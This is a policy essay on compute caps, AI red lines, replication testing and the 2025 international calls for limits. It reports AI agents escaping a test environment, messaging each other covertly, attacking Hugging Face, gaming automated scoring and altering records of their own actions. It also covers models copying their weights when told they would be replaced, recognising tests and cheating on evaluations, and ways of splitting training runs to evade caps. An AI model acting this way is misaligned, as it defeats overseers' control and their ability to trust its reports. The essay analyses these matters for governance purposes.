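It is hard to be confident in December 2026 that the plan is still technically sufficient. The version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 still describes it as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. The draft calls for close monitoring of training but only light monitoring of inference, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, and AI systems now do a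 growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

### A pause button in the hardware

The "Compute Pause Button" proposal, which Al Ramiah and colleagues first published in June 2025, is meant to make a forbidden training run physically difficult as well as illegal. It takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI work on verification, but relies more on the chips and the companies that sell them. Manufacturers would build limits into the hardware. One option is offline licensing, where a chip works only while it holds a valid permit, which it can check without an internet connection. Another is to let chips connect only in fixed groups, so nobody can assemble a huge cluster from small ones. A global registry would record who owns each chip, sellers would have to verify their customers, and governments would control exports and limit production.

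A limit built into each chip cannot by itself enforce a cap on a model's training compute. In a run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each chip performs only 10^19 operations. A chip serving ordinary customers at the same utilisation performs that many in seven hours. The hardware would therefore have to detect how many chips are working together, so restricting connections matters as much as counting operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready. Limits built into new chips would also not affect the millions already in use, which is why the MIRI draft starts by finding existing chips.

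The two proposals also respond differently to better algorithms. MIRI's proposal would restrict the research that produces them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Scientists could continue that research, but the panel would have to act quickly and rely on imprecise capability tests.

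### Better algorithms

A fixed cap limits the operations used in training, but people fear capability, and developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, about the scale of the largest runs known in early 2025.

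The traditional estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, whose result *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports as a halving every 8.4 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed to isolate the effect of algorithms, and finds much slower progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that includes post-training. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score.

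| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Today's equivalent of a 10^25 run in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 4 × 10^25 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (80% range: 2 to 50) | 10^28 |
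| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 4 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |

The last column extends each rate for three years, and the evidence for all the rates is poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the published estimates Epoch collected have error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the apparent progress may come from models that do well on tests but less well on real work.

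The high estimates also include distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation counts in full when assessing the risk that small developers will soon match today's best models, because the teachers they need already exist. It would help less in building models far beyond today's best, since there would be no larger teachers under a cap.

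A cap might slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. According to figures Epoch AI quotes from the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers who could not keep scaling up would miss such gains. But the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

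Even at the slower rates, a fixed cap becomes much less effective within a few years. Officials can keep lowering it, but Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that this will no longer work if a single consumer graphics card ever becomes enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. The case for a cap therefore depends on also limiting research, which is much less popular, or on needing the cap only for a short time.

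Falling prices for using AI are a separate trend from falling training compute requirements, though people often quote the two together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 8-month halving in training compute next to an estimate of threefold yearly progress, which other researchers derived from the cost of running open models. A company can make a finished model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train the next one. Lower running costs make an existing dangerous model harder to control, but they do not by themselves let anyone train a better one under the cap.

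### Gains after pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year, while physical compute grows about 4.5-fold. Algorithms and post-training account for the remaining factor of nearly seven, and a limit on pretraining alone would not restrict either. Post-training can also take very little compute. For EngGPT2, it took about 4,000 chip-hours, less than 2 percent of what pretraining used.

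The MIRI draft deals with part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. It does not cover the improvement some models show when they spend longer on a problem, because that happens during use. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of extra thinking may require clusters large enough to be monitored already. That would help only if the monitors checked what the models were doing, as well as whether someone was training a new one.

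### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also evade a cap by splitting a training run among sites too small for anyone to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It compares dividing a run among cloud providers to the way money launderers split deposits to stay below reporting limits. The strongest sceptic in its account is a writer named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

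The published examples are still small. By the 6ND estimate, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of MIRI's cap. But the 16-chip limit leaves less margin because several clusters can share the work. If one 16-chip cluster needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, then 24 of them, with chips worth about $12 million in total, would need a month if splitting the work lost no efficiency.

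The draft tries to prevent this by treating any chips networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and by banning research into distributed training. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. All of these measures make cheating harder, but the last two also make the regime more intrusive for everyone else. They would probably stop a company, because its employees might talk and it could lose its business. A government hiding a project on its own territory would be much harder to stop, and the draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to detect it.

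### Dangerous models below the cap, harmless ones above it

Any cap could turn out to be too high, so the MIRI draft provides for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the results are alarming, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the cap for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that requires American and Chinese agreement.

That still means discovering the mistake after someone has trained the model. Barnett explains that this would be hard to undo because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. This is the best argument for setting a cap well below the level that currently looks dangerous.

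A low cap also covers more harmless work. EngGPT2, at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft lets the technical body exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP, but each exemption restores the official discretion that a cap is meant to remove. Monitoring would also extend well beyond the companies that build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

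Under a cap, people could keep using existing models but would lose whatever larger models would have offered, and that loss would grow each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if current trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

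## Can a forbidden capability be defined and tested?

A capability red line, unlike a compute cap, targets the feared ability directly. To turn one into law, legislators must define the ability precisely enough for a company to know whether its model has it, and testers must be able to detect it.

### The Beijing red lines

The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The participants set out five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they agreed in Beijing that March:

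- Replication and improvement: a system should not be able to copy itself, improve itself or create systems at least as capable unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- Power-seeking: a system should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- Weapons: a system should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
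- Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Only the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from being *able* to do something. The line on power-seeking forbids conduct, which testers can observe only if the model engages in it. Whether a model crosses the line on weapons depends on how much it helps people, so the most direct test is to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

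The scientists wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A later statement from the same group, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specifies that developers must show this to their national authorities. After the first meeting, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

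Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Other groups have since drawn up longer lists. A 2025 workshop in Athens added large-scale manipulation, control of critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons, among others. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to governments in September 2025.

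These lists are statements of principle, and a court could not apply them as they stand. The Beijing text does not define "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". Even the requirement of human approval is unsettled. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has established what makes approval meaningful. For example, an engineer who clicks "yes" on a thousand automated requests a day has approved them all in some sense, but perhaps not meaningfully.

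### Banning an outcome or banning its precursors

Some campaigners would instead define the ban by outcome, prohibiting any AI that could cause human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that such a rule would take effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This is slightly unfair, since a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction might apply beforehand. But a prosecutor would then have to prove that a particular model could end humanity, and a company that sincerely disagreed could not know it was breaking the law.

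An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asked how much it matters that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks) is hard to define, given that courts regularly work with fuzzy definitions. The lawyer replies that society can survive a wrong verdict on whether a death was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison discourages people from getting close to the line. An AI ban would more likely sit in product safety law and rely on fines. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying just within the rules while defeating most of their purpose.

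The lawyer instead proposes banning measurable precursors, with strict liability so that nobody has to prove intent. Nuclear agreements use thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer suggests examples such as autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

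Precursors are a better basis for a statute, but they are harder to measure in AI than in nuclear weapons, because an inspector can weigh plutonium and no instrument measures deception. The nuclear and missile figures also mainly guide inspections and export controls, so they are closer to compute thresholds than to bans. A list can also omit dangers. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 specified models and features, such as magazines holding more than ten rounds, and left many equally powerful rifles on sale. Legislators could add a general clause to cover dangers missing from the list, but that would bring back the vagueness. Anyone writing a statutory definition of superintelligence has to make the same choice between an incomplete list and a vague clause.

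### A replication ban, clause by clause

Self-replication is easier to describe than most of the candidates. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, its application code and the software it needs to run. A first draft of the law might read: *no developer may release a model that can, without human help, install a working copy of itself on a computer it has no permission to use.*

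Nearly every phrase in that sentence needs further definition. In a laboratory test, the experimenters tell the model to replicate, so if an instruction counts as "human help", no test could find a breach. "No permission" is meant to protect ordinary work, because administrators routinely have software start extra copies of a service when demand rises, and an AI agent could legitimately do that job. "Itself" is harder to define than it seems, as the results below show.

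The law also has to specify the test conditions. A model that can break into a neglected server may fail to break into a bank's. Testers could run one realistic attempt from start to finish, or they could score each step separately and combine the results, the method used in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). Scoring steps separately takes fewer resources and shows where a model fails, but the combined result depends heavily on the success rate at each step. If replication takes eight steps and a model succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, it completes all eight in 43 percent of attempts. At 50 percent per step, it completes them in 0.4 percent. A model that can retry failed steps will succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

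A law that forbids a capability should specify how hard testers must try to draw it out. A model may refuse a request that it can carry out, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so the law should require testers to disable refusals or exclude them from the count. It should also set the minimum tools, computing time and number of alternative instructions that testers must use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, describes its test results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

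Setting the pass mark is a statistical problem, because a model that sometimes succeeds can still fail every trial in a test. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 percent bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n. So 50 trials without a success are compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent. A model that can replicate in one attempt out of a hundred would pass a 50-trial test 60 percent of the time.

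That may be good enough for a product that people use once, but companies run frontier models millions of times. At a true rate of 6 percent, a thousand attempts would produce about 60 working copies. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, testers would need 3,000 trials without a success. Even at a true rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is over 99 percent. These figures also assume that real attempts resemble the trials, and someone trying to make the model replicate would do their best to make them differ.

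The burden of proof therefore determines what happens to a model that fails to replicate itself in 50 attempts. The model stays on the market if the state must prove that it can replicate. IDAIS proposes that the developer prove it can't, but 50 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 6 percent, so the statute would have to set a rate that is low enough.

Finally, somebody independent has to certify the result, and current practice falls well short of that. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR did not change its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the evaluation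 for formal oversight. A certifier under a red-line law would need a statutory right to access the model and publish its findings, and probably a source of income other than the developer.

### What replication tests have found

The early studies each tested part of the problem. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced, which concerns willingness more than ability. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that an open model that already had access to the target machine replicated itself in 70 percent of attempts. The same year, Black and colleagues split replication into 20 families of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of them. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If every try has the same chance, a 50 percent score requires a success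 rate of only about 7 percent per try.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the case for autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. Although the review appeared in October 2026, the only replication studies it considers are Pan and Black. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that current systems could not combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed for a loss of control.

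Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The rates below exclude refusals.

| Model | Release | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
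| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

GPT-5.1 would have passed almost any test a legislature might write, because its 85 failures at the task put the upper bound on its success rate at about 3.5 percent. Four months later, its successor, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse, so a certificate for one model is very little evidence about the next. The success rate also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate to 15 percent.

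The Claude and GPT models copied an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family rather than themselves, because they run on their developers' servers and cannot reach their own weights. The open models in the study copied themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The draft clause above would prohibit Qwen3.6-27B but not Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus is much better at the task. The Beijing wording, which also covers creating systems "of similar or greater abilities", would not cover Opus either, because the model it installed was weaker. To cover Opus, the clause would have to forbid installing any capable AI system without permission.

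These targets were easy, each with one known type of weakness and no defences, so the rates do not apply to well-protected networks. But they supersede the evidence the October review relied on.

As the evidence grew, the companies relaxed their treatment of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. A statutory red line would take decisions like these away from the companies.

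The weapons line is a harder case because models already on sale may cross it. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having crossed its threshold for helping novices create biological threats. Their scores passed the company's markers on three of four tests. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says laboratory studies with people might change it. But a developer that had to prove its model was below the threshold would struggle to do so with those scores.

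### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and tried to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, so the finer details are less certain than the outline.

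OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and no person had directed any of these actions.

How would the Beijing red lines apply?

| Red line | Did the agents cross it? |
|---|---|
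| Cyberattacks | Probably. They attacked on their own, and what they gained could have allowed serious harm, though the reported harm was limited |
| Power-seeking | Probably. They collected credentials and administrator rights far beyond their task, whatever their motive |
| Deception | Unclear. Some altered records of their own actions, but on a small scale and to fool the scoring software |
| Replication | Apparently not. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its model's weights |
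| Weapons | No |

The two "probably" verdicts depend on the meaning of "serious" and "unduly", which a defence lawyer would dispute. The cyberattack line is the stronger case because it forbids the ability to cause serious loss, so a regulator could act before any loss occurred.

A pre-release test would almost certainly not have prevented the intrusion. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that applied at release would not have covered it. The attack also took place during a capability test, with safeguards reduced so that testers could see what the models could do. To prevent a similar intrusion, a red line would have to cover internal use, and the law would have to treat the testing itself as hazardous.

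The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have pre-release tests. The system card, dated 9 July, reports that the model could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Two days later, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The test result could still be correct, since the internal model drove the attack and Hugging Face may not have counted as hardened. But testing one agent 50 times does not show what a thousand can do together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents sacrificed their own chances of a good score to gather information for the rest.

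Monitoring offered a better chance. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that judgment is made in hindsight.

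OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A legislator therefore has to decide whether the red line applies to the bare model or to the model with its safeguards. Testing the bare model is safer, since safeguards can fail or someone may leave them off, as OpenAI did. But developers would complain, with some justification, that the test was measuring a product they do not sell.

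### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests depend on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. OpenAI checks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than its predecessor on a set of evaluations, especially when the tasks were impossible, and hardly at all in simulations based on real use. That is encouraging for the simulations, but the difference suggests that the model can often distinguish them from the other evaluations. A model that could reliably make this distinction might hide a forbidden ability until it was certified.

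Cheating distorts the results in the other direction as well. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. The same data could therefore put the model on either side of a 100-hour statutory limit. METR considers none of the figures robust.

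METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release test does not provide. The Beijing line on deception is meant to cover models that hide their misbehaviour, but tests become less able to detect deception as models get better at it.

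### Abilities with both good and bad uses

Even with a perfect test, society would have to decide whether it wants to give up the capability. On a set of virology questions about failed experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55.5 percent correctly, while human experts averaged 22.1 percent. Someone making a vaccine needs help with failed experiments as much as someone making a weapon. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judges that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, which favours defenders for now. A ban on models that can find unknown weaknesses would deprive defenders of this help, and attackers could turn to models from countries without the ban.

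Lawmakers could forbid only the ability to carry out the last steps of an attack, which have fewer innocent uses, but testers would then have less warning before a model crossed the line. Lawmakers could also restrict who can use the capability, as OpenAI does by giving vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. But that rule would license users while still allowing the model to exist, and the model behind most of the July intrusion had no users outside OpenAI.

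## What did the international calls of 2025 ask for, and what followed?

In the autumn of 2025, two international campaigns asked for hard limits on AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any red line for frontier models. They have set up a scientific panel and a forum for talks at the United Nations, and groups of them have signed declarations about testing, reporting and oversight.

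### The pause letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The signatories, more than 1,100 at first, included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover systems already on the market or AI research as a whole.

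The letter's proposed pause was a temporary cap on model size, but OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known exactly what the cap was. The letter also did not specify how anyone would verify a pause. The laboratories kept training models, and no government stopped them.

The next attempt relied on company promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies also promised that, in the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that threshold.

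On paper, that promise goes further than California's law, which requires a framework but not a commitment to stop. But each company chose its own threshold, and nobody could enforce the promise. Several people who welcomed the commitments in the same announcement expected governments to build on them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, took the stepping-stone view, saying they helped to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

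### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations supported it at launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now reports more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

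The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. So did several leading Chinese computer scientists, while Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, also signed. SB 53 has no red lines, and Newsom signed the bill into law a week after the campaign began. Wiener could consistently support both the law and the campaign, because a state legislator can reasonably think that some limits only make sense if other countries adopt them too.

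The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the red lines to be clear and verifiable, and to build on existing international rules and company commitments. The main change from the Seoul commitments is that all developers of advanced AI would be held to the same thresholds, instead of each choosing its own.

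The text does not specify those thresholds. The organisers say that scientists and diplomats will have to define them together, so the campaign does not focus on endorsing particular ones. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, since people who disagree about self-replication or surveillance could still support the principle. It also made the request easier for governments to avoid, because a minister could welcome red lines in general without having a draft to accept or refuse.

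The organisers do give ten examples of what an agreement could prohibit. Six are use bans or close to it:

- letting AI decide on the launch of nuclear weapons
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or secretly manipulating children
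- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

The other four concern the AI systems themselves. They cover the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. Some of these ideas come from the Beijing statement of 2024.

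In these examples, the lines on self-replication and shutdown would prohibit *developing* such a system, whereas the weapons line would prohibit only *deploying* one. A company could therefore still train a model that helps with biological weapons and keep it for internal use. Negotiators would have to close that gap or accept it.

The organisers also suggested a timetable. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's new scientific panel could publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. A UN meeting in Geneva in July could then summarise a worldwide consultation. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty. This last step would only start the negotiations that the Call wants governments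 to have finished by then.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its second major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

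The first signatories came from an unusually wide political range. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and former Irish president Mary Robinson are among those who signed both this statement and the Global Call.

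FLI published a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent favoured the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the 5 percent figure, because the other 95 percent would include anyone who wants a few safety rules but no ban, or who has no opinion. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of support for the statement, though FLI is a campaigning organisation and released the poll to promote its own proposal.

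Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. But the proposal would prohibit a class of development until certain conditions hold, which fits the usual meaning of a moratorium well. Russell's point is better read as a claim about the burden of proof. Developers would have to persuade scientists and the public before going ahead, whereas today others have to persuade a government to stop them.

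The two conditions would need a lot of work before they could go into a law. The statement does not specify who decides whether scientists have reached a consensus, how large a majority counts as public buy-in, or whether Americans can give that consent for everyone else. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the statement's introduction, superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in Hardin's announcement it outperforms them on "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet the second definition years before the first.

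| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What it would prohibit | Dangerous uses and behaviours, which governments would choose | Development of one class of system |
| Who would act | Governments, through an international agreement | Not specified |
| When the prohibition would end | No end planned | When both conditions hold |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None |

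A red line could apply to models already on sale, as the biology results for GPT-5.6 suggest. A superintelligence ban, by contrast, concerns a system that nobody is known to have built, so lawmakers would have to ban steps toward it, such as very large training runs (as in MIRI's draft treaty) or certain kinds of research. People who agree that superintelligence should be delayed may still disagree sharply about what to ban today to prevent it.

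### From New Delhi to New York

The UN built most of the forums in the organisers' timetable. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced its 40 members at the India summit, according to UN India. In his speech there, he asked for evidence-based rules and shared technical standards, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). The Global Call organisers' account of the campaign's progress mentions a workshop they held during the summit, but no government endorsement of a red line there.

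The panel warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. GDN Online reported that it was "not intended to forge a treaty", so it could not have achieved the Call's aim. It did widen participation. Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

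The Hugging Face intrusion that same month made the subject more urgent. On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and on independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He addressed the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, which are the ones that could enforce such limits.

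Two weeks later, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint declaration led by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

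This last clause is the closest any government statement of 2026 comes to the Global Call, because it assumes that states will share thresholds. But crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. FLI considered the week's calls for pacing and coordination inadequate. In Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the institute asked every country to require licences before development and before release, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

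### The United States and China

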